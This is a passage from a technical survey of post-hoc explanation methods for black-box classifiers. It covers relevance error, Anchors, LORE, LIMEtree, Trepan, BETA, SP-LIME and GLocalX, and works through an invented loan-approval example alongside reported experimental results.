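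*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) compares training a predictive model on another model's labels with training it on that model's probabilities. In its theoretical analysis, a second model trained on an ideal first model's probabilities learns the correct probabilities, whereas training on labels distorts them. Labels may still produce a more accurate classifier. For explanation, probabilities seem the better default because they retain how close f was to the other answer, but labels are necessary when f returns nothing else.

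### What a small loss allows a reader to infer

A reader may take an explanation to mean that f gives similar outputs for similar inputs that share the listed features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) measures this directly with the relevance error, which is the average loss between f(x) and f's output on other inputs that g scores the same as x. This error resembles the precision of a rule, but it also applies to explanations that give feature weights.

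The method requires g to equal f exactly at x and to use at most k features. For example, an interest rate of 8% breaks down into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. The loss is a quarter of the squared difference between f and g. If labels are coded as −1 and +1, the loss is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match, so the average loss is the share of inputs for which f and g give different labels.

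Minimising relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, but ordinary fidelity error limits it. Suppose each feature of a perturbation matches x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where a larger c means a narrower neighbourhood. All k features then match with that probability to the power k. On the perturbations where they match, g outputs f(x), so any change in f counts towards the fidelity error. It follows that:

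relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k × fidelity error

With five features, the multiplier is 32 when c is 0, which makes every combination equally likely, and about 1.3 when c is 3. A small fidelity error is therefore much better evidence about relevance when the neighbourhood is narrow than when it is wide.

In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error than the two algorithms they propose, because its surrogate does not have to match f at x. Both algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME across the settings they tried. However, they designed the algorithms with relevance error in mind, and it remains to be shown that readers draw better conclusions from the resulting explanations.

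Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, doubt that such explanations reveal much about a complicated f. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that f could be, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random noise. They prove that the gradient at one point isn't informative if f could be any differentiable function. For example, if f has a value of 2 and slopes of (2, −1) at (3, 4), it could still do almost anything a short distance away. They prove similar results for Shapley values when f could be any decision tree.

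Explanations become informative if we know that f is simple enough, for example because its slopes and curvature are small. They can also become informative if their provider guarantees that they hold throughout a region around x. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are meaningless for auditing.

That conclusion seems too strong for a surrogate published with its neighbourhood and its loss on fresh perturbations, because the loss provides evidence about a region rather than a single point. But the loss is an average over a sample, so f could differ from the surrogate on a small part of the neighbourhood without raising it much. An auditor who needs a guarantee for every applicant would have to know more about f than its outputs on a sample.

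## Anchors and LORE: rules and trees instead of linear weights

A linear surrogate gives a weight for an applicant's debt, but doesn't show which other applicants that weight applies to. That depends on the kernel used in the fit, and hardly anyone could tell from the kernel width whether an applicant with a higher income is included. An if-then rule contains the conditions under which it applies. For example, if the rule is that f refuses nearly everyone who owes more than 10,000 and earns between 20,000 and 35,000, a reader can check whether any other person meets both conditions.

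Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, return to the positive weight that LIME gives "not" in a film review containing "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the rating more positive. The corresponding rule is that f rates a text as positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", so the rule doesn't apply to the second review.

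### Precision, coverage and confidence

An anchor for an input x is a set of conditions that x meets and that nearly always leads f to give the label it gave x. Two quantities describe it:

precision(A) = share of perturbations meeting A that get the same label as x

coverage(A) = share of all perturbations that meet A

The required precision, tau, is usually 0.95. Software can only estimate precision from a sample, so Ribeiro and colleagues require it to reach tau with high probability:

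P(precision(A) ≥ tau) ≥ 1 − delta

Setting delta to 0.05 requires 95% confidence that the rule holds for the required 95% of inputs. If several rules qualify, the method returns the one with the largest coverage. An earlier version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule instead. Short rules tend to cover more people, but a rule with one rare condition can cover fewer than a rule with two common ones.

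In the general objective, the model class is the set of rules that x satisfies, and the method caps the disagreement with f at 5% instead of minimising it. It uses no kernel. Anchors users set the precision they require and then find out how large a region the rule can cover. In LIME, the user chooses the kernel width first, and the quality of the line's fit depends on that choice. Sarpong and Commey treat anchors as a borderline case in their survey of attribution methods because a rule doesn't assign a number to each feature.

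### The refused applicant again

Everything in this example is invented. The applicant earns 28,000, owes 12,000 and started her job last year. Suppose f refuses anyone who owes more than 10,000 and earns less than 45,000, unless they have spent over twenty years in the same job, and approves everyone else. Her linear explanation was:

g = 0.66 − 0.21 × (income from 20,000 to 35,000) − 0.25 × (debt above 10,000)

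To find an anchor, we need a population. Let 30% of applicants owe more than 10,000, 65% earn less than 45,000, and 2% have over twenty years in the job, with time in the job unrelated to the rest. To test a rule on tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the values in the rule and take the rest of the row from a randomly chosen row of real data. That gives:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
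| none | 29% | 100% |
| income from 20,000 to 35,000 | 29% | 37% |
| under two years in the job | 29% | 20% |
| debt above 10,000 | 64% | 30% |
| debt above 10,000, under two years in the job | 65% | 6% |
| debt above 10,000, income from 20,000 to 35,000 | 98% | 15% |
| all three | 100% | 3% |

The anchor is therefore "debt above 10,000 and income from 20,000 to 35,000", with a precision of 98% and a coverage of 15%. Adding her short time in the job as a third condition would raise the precision to 100% but reduce the coverage to 3%.

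She still can't tell from the anchor what would get her approved. The anchor gives sufficient conditions for refusal, and f also refuses people with her debt who earn 40,000. The rule stops at 35,000 only because the income range ends there. Cutting numeric features into ranges can create arbitrary thresholds, which the Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations.

The anchor also depends on how we draw the perturbations. Suppose 98% of the people who owe more than 10,000 earn less than 45,000. If we sample real applicants with large debts instead of assigning large debts to random applicants, the precision of "debt above 10,000" rises from 64% to 96%. Debt alone is then an anchor, with twice the coverage of the previous one. This shorter rule is better for predicting decisions about real applicants, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know which features f uses, because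 it omits income.

For text, the software replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another photograph. An image-recognition network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% probability when the dog's patches appeared underwater or above a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such images are unrealistic and that these image rules don't let users compare explanations across photographs.

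Unusual perturbations can also expose strange behaviour. For one system that answered questions about a photograph, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The system still answered "dog" when the perturbed question asked about a floor or a toenail.

### How the search works

A table with 30 columns allows over a billion combinations of conditions, so the software builds rules one condition at a time:

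1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that x meets.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the best ten.
4. Record any rule that reaches the required precision with enough confidence, if its coverage beats that of the best anchor so far.
5. Drop rules whose coverage is no larger than that anchor's, and return to step 2 until none remain.

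Keeping ten rules instead of one makes this a beam search. If the software kept only the best rule, an unlucky choice at the start would stay in it to the end. Step 5 is safe because adding a condition never increases coverage.

Step 3 takes the most computation because every estimate requires running f. The software treats it as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the others. Each candidate rule is a machine, and running f on one perturbation that satisfies the rule is one play. The reward is 1 if f keeps the label and 0 if not.

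The bandit method, KL-LUCB, keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each rule's precision. When looking for a single best rule, it selects the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound, then draws one more perturbation for each. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than 0.1. In the loan example, it would soon stop sampling rules with a precision of 29% and use its queries to compare rules whose precisions are closer.

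The software must then check the winning rule's precision against tau. Even a rule without exceptions needs 59 successes in a row before we can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. By a similar calculation, a rule with a true precision of 98% needs roughly 250 perturbations, and one with 95.5% needs roughly 11,000. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest capping the number of samples in such cases. Their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes each. *MAnchors* (2025) reuses and transforms rules from earlier explanations to speed up the search.

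### Rules that cover little, and rules that conflict

An exact copy of x is always a valid anchor, so the search always has a rule to return, but that rule may be useless for other instances. For example, f gave one man in a census dataset a 0.57 probability of earning over 50,000 dollars. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, sex, age range, schooling and occupation, because almost any change to his record changed the label. *Anchors* concedes that a linear explanation may be better here. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) describes the same weakness, noting that rules near the decision boundary can become complex or cover very few cases.

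Anchors can have low coverage outside borderline cases too. For a neural network predicting whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test data. For boosted trees on the same data, the average was 4.8%, although ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the data. On loan data, single anchors covered 17% to 29%.

Two anchors can also give opposite predictions for the same person. Suppose f predicts refusal for at least 95% of the people who meet one rule and approval for at least 95% of those who meet another. Anyone who meets both is an exception to one of them, so the overlap is at most 5% of the sum of the two coverages. If the rules cover 15% and 25% of people, they can conflict for at most 2% of people. This bound assumes that both precisions are measured on the same population, which isn't guaranteed when each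 rule has its own altered rows. Ribeiro and colleagues think conflicts are unlikely, but if one occurred they would warn the user and perhaps raise the required precision.

### Can people use the rules?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student saw ten predictions, then one explanation, then a second, and after each step tried to predict f's output on ten new cases. They were asked to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each student saw LIME explanations for either the census data or the re-arrest data, and anchors for the other. The students also predicted a system's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs.

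In the table, "answered" is the share of cases for which students made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right.

| Task | Precision: LIME | Precision: anchors | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest, one explanation | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
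| Re-arrest, two explanations | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students mostly knew when to abstain with anchors, but with LIME they were often confident and wrong. On the first photograph, their predictions were less accurate with LIME than without any explanation, where 61.5% were right. They were also faster with anchors. After seeing one explanation of the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction with an anchor and 28.5 seconds with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

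Anchors' advantage is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. After two explanations of the income model, students with LIME were slightly more precise and answered more often, so they got roughly 71% of all cases right, compared with 54% for anchors. Students were also told to answer only when very confident, which suits a method designed for precision. The samples are small; for example, the 97.8% for re-arrest comes from about 32 answers. The study supports using anchors where avoiding wrong guesses matters most and "I don't know" is acceptable, but not where someone has to predict every case.

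Simulated users gave a similar result on a larger scale. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, anchors were right for 93% to 99.7% of the test inputs they covered. LIME's linear explanations, applied to every test input, were right for 66% to 81%. This is a hard test for LIME, because its explanations are only meant to hold near x. When the simulated user applied LIME only above a probability threshold, tuned to match the anchors' precision, neither method consistently covered more inputs. A real user couldn't tune the threshold this way, because the tuning used the test data.

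Two of the anchor averages, 94.8% and 93.4%, were below the required 95%. The guarantee applies to the perturbations, so it doesn't automatically extend to new people.

### LORE: neighbours on both sides of the decision

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs information about people whom f approves. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method designed to provide it. LORE collects perturbations with both labels and fits a decision tree to them. It then extracts a rule for the actual decision and counterfactual rules, which give conditions for the opposite decision.

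LORE generates its perturbations with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection. It starts with 500 copies of x and gives each a score:

score = (1 if f gives the wanted label) + (1 − distance from x) − (1 if identical to x)

Distances run from 0 to 1, so a copy at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if it has the wanted label and 0.9 if it doesn't. In each of ten generations, the algorithm keeps the high-scoring copies, swaps values between pairs of them, and replaces some values with random draws from the data. One run searches for close neighbours with the same label as x and another for close neighbours with the opposite label. Together they produce about 1,000 perturbations, concentrated around the decision boundary near x. This concentration takes the place of a kernel, and the tree weights all the perturbations equally.

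The rule consists of the conditions on the path that x takes through the tree. For the counterfactuals, LORE looks at every end point with the opposite label, counts how many conditions on its path x fails to meet, and keeps the paths with the fewest. For the invented applicant, the result might be:

```
rule:            debt above 9,900 and income up to 44,600  ->  refuse
counterfactual:  debt up to 9,900                          ->  approve
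counterfactual:  debt above 9,900 and income above 44,600  ->  approve
```

The tree sets its own thresholds, so the rule isn't tied to the range from 20,000 to 35,000. It covers about 29% of applicants, nearly twice as many as the anchor. The applicant also learns that she could reduce her debt by 2,100 or earn 16,600 more.

With a debt of 9,900 she would get the loan, but with an income just above 44,600 she wouldn't, because f's threshold is 45,000. LORE makes the smallest change that alters the tree's answer, so the changed application sits right at the tree's boundary, where a small error in the tree is most likely to make the suggestion wrong.

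This problem is common in the experiments of Guidotti and colleagues. They used German credit records, US census incomes and risk scores for criminal defendants, with a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine as f. On average across these datasets and models, the tree's label matched f's for 96.2% of the explained inputs, but for only 58.8% of the counterfactual applications. So in about four cases out of ten, someone who made the suggested change would have received the same decision as before. One extra query to f, made before showing the suggestion, would catch each of these cases.

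The smallest set of changes isn't always the easiest to make. The changes derived from a tree may include being younger or of a different race, and the paper notes that nobody can act on such advice.

### How LORE compares with LIME and Anchors

The table shows the share of explained inputs for which the surrogate and f gave the same label. LIME's explanations used two to ten features, and the comparison takes LIME's best score.

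| Black-box model | Credit: LORE / LIME | Defendants: LORE / LIME | Income: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE did better in six of nine cases, including all three random forests, whose stepped outputs are easier to fit with a tree than with a line. Guidotti and colleagues also report that LORE's fidelity over the neighbourhood is higher and less variable than LIME's. This is weaker evidence because they measure fidelity on the sample used to fit each surrogate, so LORE is tested on a compact sample and LIME on a spread-out one. They also score the surrogates on labels, which LORE's tree learns directly, whereas LIME usually fits a regression to probabilities.

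LORE's genetic algorithm seems to matter mainly for the counterfactuals. A simpler method took the 100 nearest real records, added random ones and repeated some to balance the two labels. Its trees matched f on the explained input slightly more often than LORE's (96.8% against 96.2%), but only 49.1% of its counterfactuals were right.

LORE's rules had similar precision to those of Anchors, consistently larger coverage, and greater stability. To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues compared rules from ten runs on the same input, calculating the fraction of features in either of two rules that appeared in both. For the support vector machine on credit data, the average was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, but on the defendants' data the two were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70.

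The methods can still give different rules for the same person. For one applicant in the credit data, both rules included a "critical" credit history. LORE added the loan amount, housing and the absence of other debtors, while Anchors added only the loan duration. Both rules can be accurate, because f may give the same label throughout two different but overlapping regions.

The paper calls LORE parameter-free, in contrast to LIME, where the user sets the number of features, and Anchors, where the user sets a precision threshold. LORE's user sets nothing, but its developers chose the number of perturbations and generations and the rates of swapping and replacement. LORE also has no target precision, so a user who needs a rule with 95% precision must measure its precision afterwards.

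### One tree for several classes

LORE as published handles two labels. A lender might have three outcomes: approve, refer to a human, and refuse. LIMEtree, the single regression tree that Sokol and Flach fit to all the class probabilities at once, might look like this in the invented loan case:

```
debt above 10,000?
   no:   approve 0.55, refer 0.30, refuse 0.15
   yes:  income from 20,000 to 35,000?
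            yes:  approve 0.20, refer 0.30, refuse 0.50
            no:   approve 0.41, refer 0.34, refuse 0.25
```

The three probabilities at each end point add up to 1. Among people with large debts, being in the applicant's income range lowers the probability of approval by 0.21 and of referral by 0.04, and raises the probability of refusal by 0.25. Three linear surrogates that had each selected different features couldn't show this shift. But all classes in the tree share the same questions, so if referral depended mostly on time in the job, the tree would need extra branches that clutter the explanation of the other two outcomes.

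### Neural decision trees inside LIME

An ordinary tree jumps from one output to another at each threshold, while f may change gradually. To smooth these jumps, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (March 2026) fits an ordinary tree to LIME's perturbations and rewrites it as a small neural network. A question such as "is debt above 10,000?" would normally produce −1 or +1. The network instead uses tanh(gamma × (value − threshold)), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. Training then adjusts all the thresholds and outputs together to reduce the weighted squared error.

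The experiments test explanations of a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. Fidelity is R² on perturbations around the input. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the feature weights from repeated runs, where 1 means the weights stayed in the same proportions.

| Dataset | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
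|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
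| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven datasets. The linear surrogate had the highest fidelity on Ames Housing and beat the ordinary tree by a wide margin on Diabetes. On both datasets, f was apparently nearly linear around the inputs, and a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope. Trees are therefore not a general improvement on linear surrogates, and fitting both requires no more queries to f than fitting one.

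On Digits, fidelity improved but stability clearly declined. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* argues that some variation between runs reflects the surrogate's greater flexibility and may help find the most faithful explanation. That would help someone who compares many runs, but a user who runs the software only once can't tell how typical the resulting explanation is.

The smoothing also makes the rules less exact. In the experiments, gamma is 1, so a value half a unit above the threshold produces 0.46 instead of 1. Unless the later adjustment makes the splits much sharper, the output mixes several end points. The path through the tree then only approximately describes the surrogate, which itself approximates f.

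### Is there a local rule list?

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they named rule lists as a possible model class, along with linear models and trees. None of the 15 LIME variants compared in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a rule list, though a method outside that comparison may. Anchors and LORE don't produce rule lists either, since an anchor is a single rule with no "else" and LORE extracts separate rules from a tree.

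One could fit a rule list locally by drawing LORE's perturbations, labeling them with f, and running the rule-list algorithm of Angelino and colleagues on them. The applicant could then see what happens when the first rule doesn't apply, which an anchor doesn't show. But each later rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so a reader has to remember their negations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people find short, separate rules easier to interpret than decision lists or trees. For one decision about one person, a rule with its nearest counterfactuals probably contains most of what a list would add.

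## Trepan and other global surrogates

An anchor that covers 15% of a lender's applicants is enough to explain one refusal, but someone checking the whole model would need many such rules, and these might still miss some applicants. A global surrogate drops the locality kernel and uses one simple model to approximate the black box across all inputs.

### The objective without a kernel

Side by side, the two objectives are:

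```
local:   minimise  sum over perturbations z of pi_x(z) × loss(f(z), g(z'))  +  Omega(g)
global:  minimise  average over inputs z from the data of loss(f(z), g(z))  +  Omega(g)
```

The input being explained, x, appears only in the local objective, where it determines the kernel weights and the 0s and 1s of z'. A local method therefore fits a new surrogate for each applicant, while a global method fits one for all of them. The global surrogate normally uses income itself as a feature, because "inside her income range" is defined only relative to a particular applicant.

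We can test a global surrogate in the same way as any predictive model, by holding back some records and counting how often g and f agree on them. Take the invented lender again, whose model f refuses anyone who owes more than 10,000 and earns less than 45,000, unless they have spent over twenty years in the same job. Let 30% of applicants owe more than 10,000, and let 98% of those people earn less than 45,000. As before, 2% of applicants have over twenty years in the job. A tree with a single question then does remarkably well:

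```
debt above 10,000?
   yes:  refuse
   no:   approve
```

The surrogate gives the same label as f for 98.8% of applicants. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree with f for 71% of them, so a fidelity figure means little without a constant surrogate's score for comparison.

One question is enough here because f is nearly that simple for this population. Usually f behaves differently in different regions, so a global surrogate needs more branches or rules to follow it. For example, a straight line can follow the cubic near zero, but the best line fitted without a kernel rose steeply at a point where the curve falls.

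### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan, an algorithm from 1996, extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network. Ordinary tree learners have trouble with the lower branches because each question divides the data. If 300 records split evenly, only about nine reach each end point after five questions. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoid this shortage by asking the network to label as many new inputs as the tree needs. The procedure is:

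1. Run the network on the training records and use its answers as the labels.
2. Choose the end point of the tree where another question could improve fidelity most.
3. If fewer than 1,000 records reach that point, generate more that meet the conditions on the path to it, and run the network on them.
4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's classes there, then try to extend it into an m-of-n question.
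5. Close a new branch if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs that reach it get the same class.
6. Repeat until the tree has 15 questions or every branch is closed.

In step 2, each end point gets the score:

(share of inputs that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there)

Trepan scores each leaf by the share of all inputs that reach it and that the tree classifies differently from the black box. A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 60%, scores 0.04. A leaf that 60% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.03, so Trepan splits the smaller, less faithful leaf first.

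In step 3, Trepan generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 applicants, and f approves only about 12 of the 300 with large debts. Those 12 approvals are very little evidence for locating the income threshold. Trepan would add 700 generated people with large debts, and f would approve about 254 of them, because drawing income separately from debt makes high earners with large debts far more common than in reality. The tree can then locate the threshold near 45,000. But it uses one of its 15 questions on a distinction that affects few real applicants, and in other datasets this sampling may generate impossible combinations.

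An m-of-n question is whether at least m of n conditions hold. For example, a 2-of-3 question could be whether at least two of these conditions hold: debt above 10,000, income below 45,000, and under two years in the job. An ordinary tree needs five questions to express the same thing. Trepan starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one with each addition.

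Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on held-out records from four datasets, using networks with at most one hidden layer. They also trained C4.5, a standard tree learner, on the true labels.

| Data | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: Trepan | Fidelity: Trepan | Questions: C4.5 | Questions: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
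| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters dataset. So learning from the network worked better than learning from the data directly, probably because the network could label as many examples as the tree needed.

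Counting questions makes Trepan's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n question can contain many conditions. Measured in conditions, Trepan's trees were still much smaller than C4.5's on the protein data (36 against 155), but about twice as large on the promoter data (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik argue from these counts that the trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they didn't test this on readers.

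On the promoters, the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity. Each example either is or isn't a promoter, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The figures imply that the tree was right in about 40% of those disagreements. The tree is therefore a better classifier than its fidelity suggests, but it still describes the network wrongly wherever the two disagree.

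### Sampling realistic inputs

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also grow a tree by generating inputs for each branch, but they model the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters can differ, so one might contain people with large debts and low incomes. This makes the generated applicants more realistic than Trepan's.

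The algorithm chooses the question with the largest gain:

gain = H(before the question) − H(yes branch) − H(no branch)

H(branch) = (share of inputs in the branch) × (1 − sum over labels of (share with that label)²)

H is zero when f gives everyone in the branch the same label. In the loan example, H is 0.41 before any split. Splitting on debt reduces it to 0.02, a gain of 0.39. Splitting on whether income is below 45,000 reduces it only to 0.32, a gain of 0.09, so the tree splits on debt first.

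Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the one that this rule would build from unlimited data. The rule picks one question at a time, so even that tree may not be the most faithful of its size. Their trees had higher held-out fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree learner, in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. For classifiers, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer data, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818. For a forest trained on skin disease data, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967.

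More samples also made the trees more stable. With 2,000 samples per question, 52% of the corresponding questions matched between two extracted trees on average, and with 20,000 samples, 67% did. A third of the questions still differed, so a reader of a single tree shouldn't attach much importance to each threshold.

One result concerns a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from patients' records. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on preventing diabetes. If so, a hospital relying on the forest might withdraw the care that was keeping their risk low. A ranking of features by overall influence on the forest didn't reveal this pattern, because none of the diagnoses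 was among the top 40.

Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data, which matters because a surrogate can introduce patterns that are absent from the model. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true labels, so the example shows how to find a fault in a model rather than how a good model behaves.

They also tested how well 46 graduate students could read the tree and a rule list for the same forest. One question asked which part of the model applied to patients on a certain type of medication. 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list, where readers had to keep track of the earlier rules.

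### BETA: rules within regions

BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations) fits a two-level set of rules, in which the outer conditions define a region and the inner rules describe f inside it. For the lender, one region might be:

```
if debt above 10,000:
     if income below 45,000 and up to 20 years in the job, then refuse
     if income 45,000 or more, then approve
```

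Anyone whom no rule covers gets a default label, here "approve". Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, choose the rules that maximise a weighted sum of five scores. The scores are higher when:

- the rules contain few conditions;
- the outer and inner conditions use different features;
- few records meet more than one rule;
- many records meet at least one rule;
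- the rules rarely disagree with f.

The user also limits the number of rules, conditions per rule and regions. Finding the best set is intractable, so BETA improves a set by deleting and exchanging rules, which guarantees at least about a fifth of the highest possible score. This is a weak guarantee of fidelity, because an empty set of rules has no conditions, overlaps or disagreements and so gets the maximum on four of the five scores.

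The experiment is better evidence. It used the medical histories of about 33,000 people and a five-layer neural network that predicted whether they were depressed. BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of records with five regions, while LIME needed about 20 local models to reach the same agreement. However, the experiment used only this dataset, and Lakkaraju and colleagues don't say whether they measured agreement on held-out records.

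In a study, 33 participants answered questions about BETA's rules with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for ordinary unordered rules and 83.7% for a rule list. Another 11 participants saw versions whose regions were defined by the features in the question. They scored 98.3% and took half as long. The questions were about what followed from the rules, so a correct answer about the rules could still be wrong about the network, whose predictions differed from those of the rules on about 15% of records.

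Trees and rules aren't always the easiest surrogates to use either. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) found that trees tended to be more accurate than additive surrogates, which add up a separate effect for each feature, but that machine learning practitioners used the additive ones more effectively.

### SP-LIME: a few explanations that cover the model

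One can also get an overall view of f by reading several local explanations. SP-LIME, the algorithm that chose the newsgroup messages in the LIME experiments, selects them so that they cover the important features without repeating each other. Ribeiro and colleagues first run LIME on every input in a dataset and record the absolute weight W(i, j) of feature j in explanation i. The importance of feature j is:

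I(j) = √(sum over i of W(i, j))

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Here are the absolute weights for four invented loan applicants:

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Time in job | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| **Importance** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

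Suppose an auditor has time to read two explanations. SP-LIME first picks the one with the highest coverage. A and C tie at 1.50, and it picks A. After that, C would add nothing, B would add 0.50 for time in the job, and D would add 0.80, so it picks D.

Finding the best set is intractable for large datasets, but this greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee holds because an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it.

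Coverage ignores the sign of a weight. If a high income helped applicant A and hurt applicant C, SP-LIME would still treat C as redundant, although an auditor would want to see both. Lakkaraju and colleagues also object that SP-LIME doesn't specify which of the chosen explanations applies to the other inputs. SP-LIME is also slow for large datasets, since explaining 1,000 applicants with 5,000 perturbations each takes five million runs of f.

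SP-LIME is still better than random selection for finding faults. In the newsgroup experiment, people picked the better classifier much more often when SP-LIME had selected the messages.

### GLocalX: merging local rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turn local rules into a global surrogate that can label any input. They start with one rule from LORE for each record and repeatedly merge the sets of rules that cover the most similar records. When two rules give the same label, a "join" widens the conditions they share and drops the others. For example:

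```
debt above 12,000 and income up to 30,000              ->  refuse
debt above 10,000 and under two years in the job       ->  refuse
joined:  debt above 10,000                             ->  refuse
```

When two rules conflict, a "cut" leaves the more faithful rule unchanged and narrows the other. Suppose the more faithful rule refuses people with debts above 10,000 and incomes below 45,000, and the other approves people with debts above 5,000 and incomes above 40,000. The cut removes the shared range from each feature of the second rule, which now approves only people with debts from 5,000 to 10,000 and incomes of at least 45,000. The second rule also stops covering some people the first rule never covered, such as someone who earns 60,000 and owes 20,000, who now meets neither rule.

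GLocalX keeps a merge only if it improves a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. At the end, it discards the least faithful rules. The table shows fidelity on held-out records, with the number of rules in brackets. The two trees were trained directly on f's labels.

| Data, black-box model | GLocalX | Pruned tree | Full tree | All local rules, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.880 (6,838) |
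| Defendants, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 (2,013) |
| Credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 (210) |

The last column shows that using all the local rules together gave the lowest fidelity on every dataset. Each rule describes f near one record, but it can also cover people far from that record, where nobody has checked it. Merging and discarding rules corrected much of this problem. On the defendants' data, the six rules that remained had far higher fidelity than the original 1,515.

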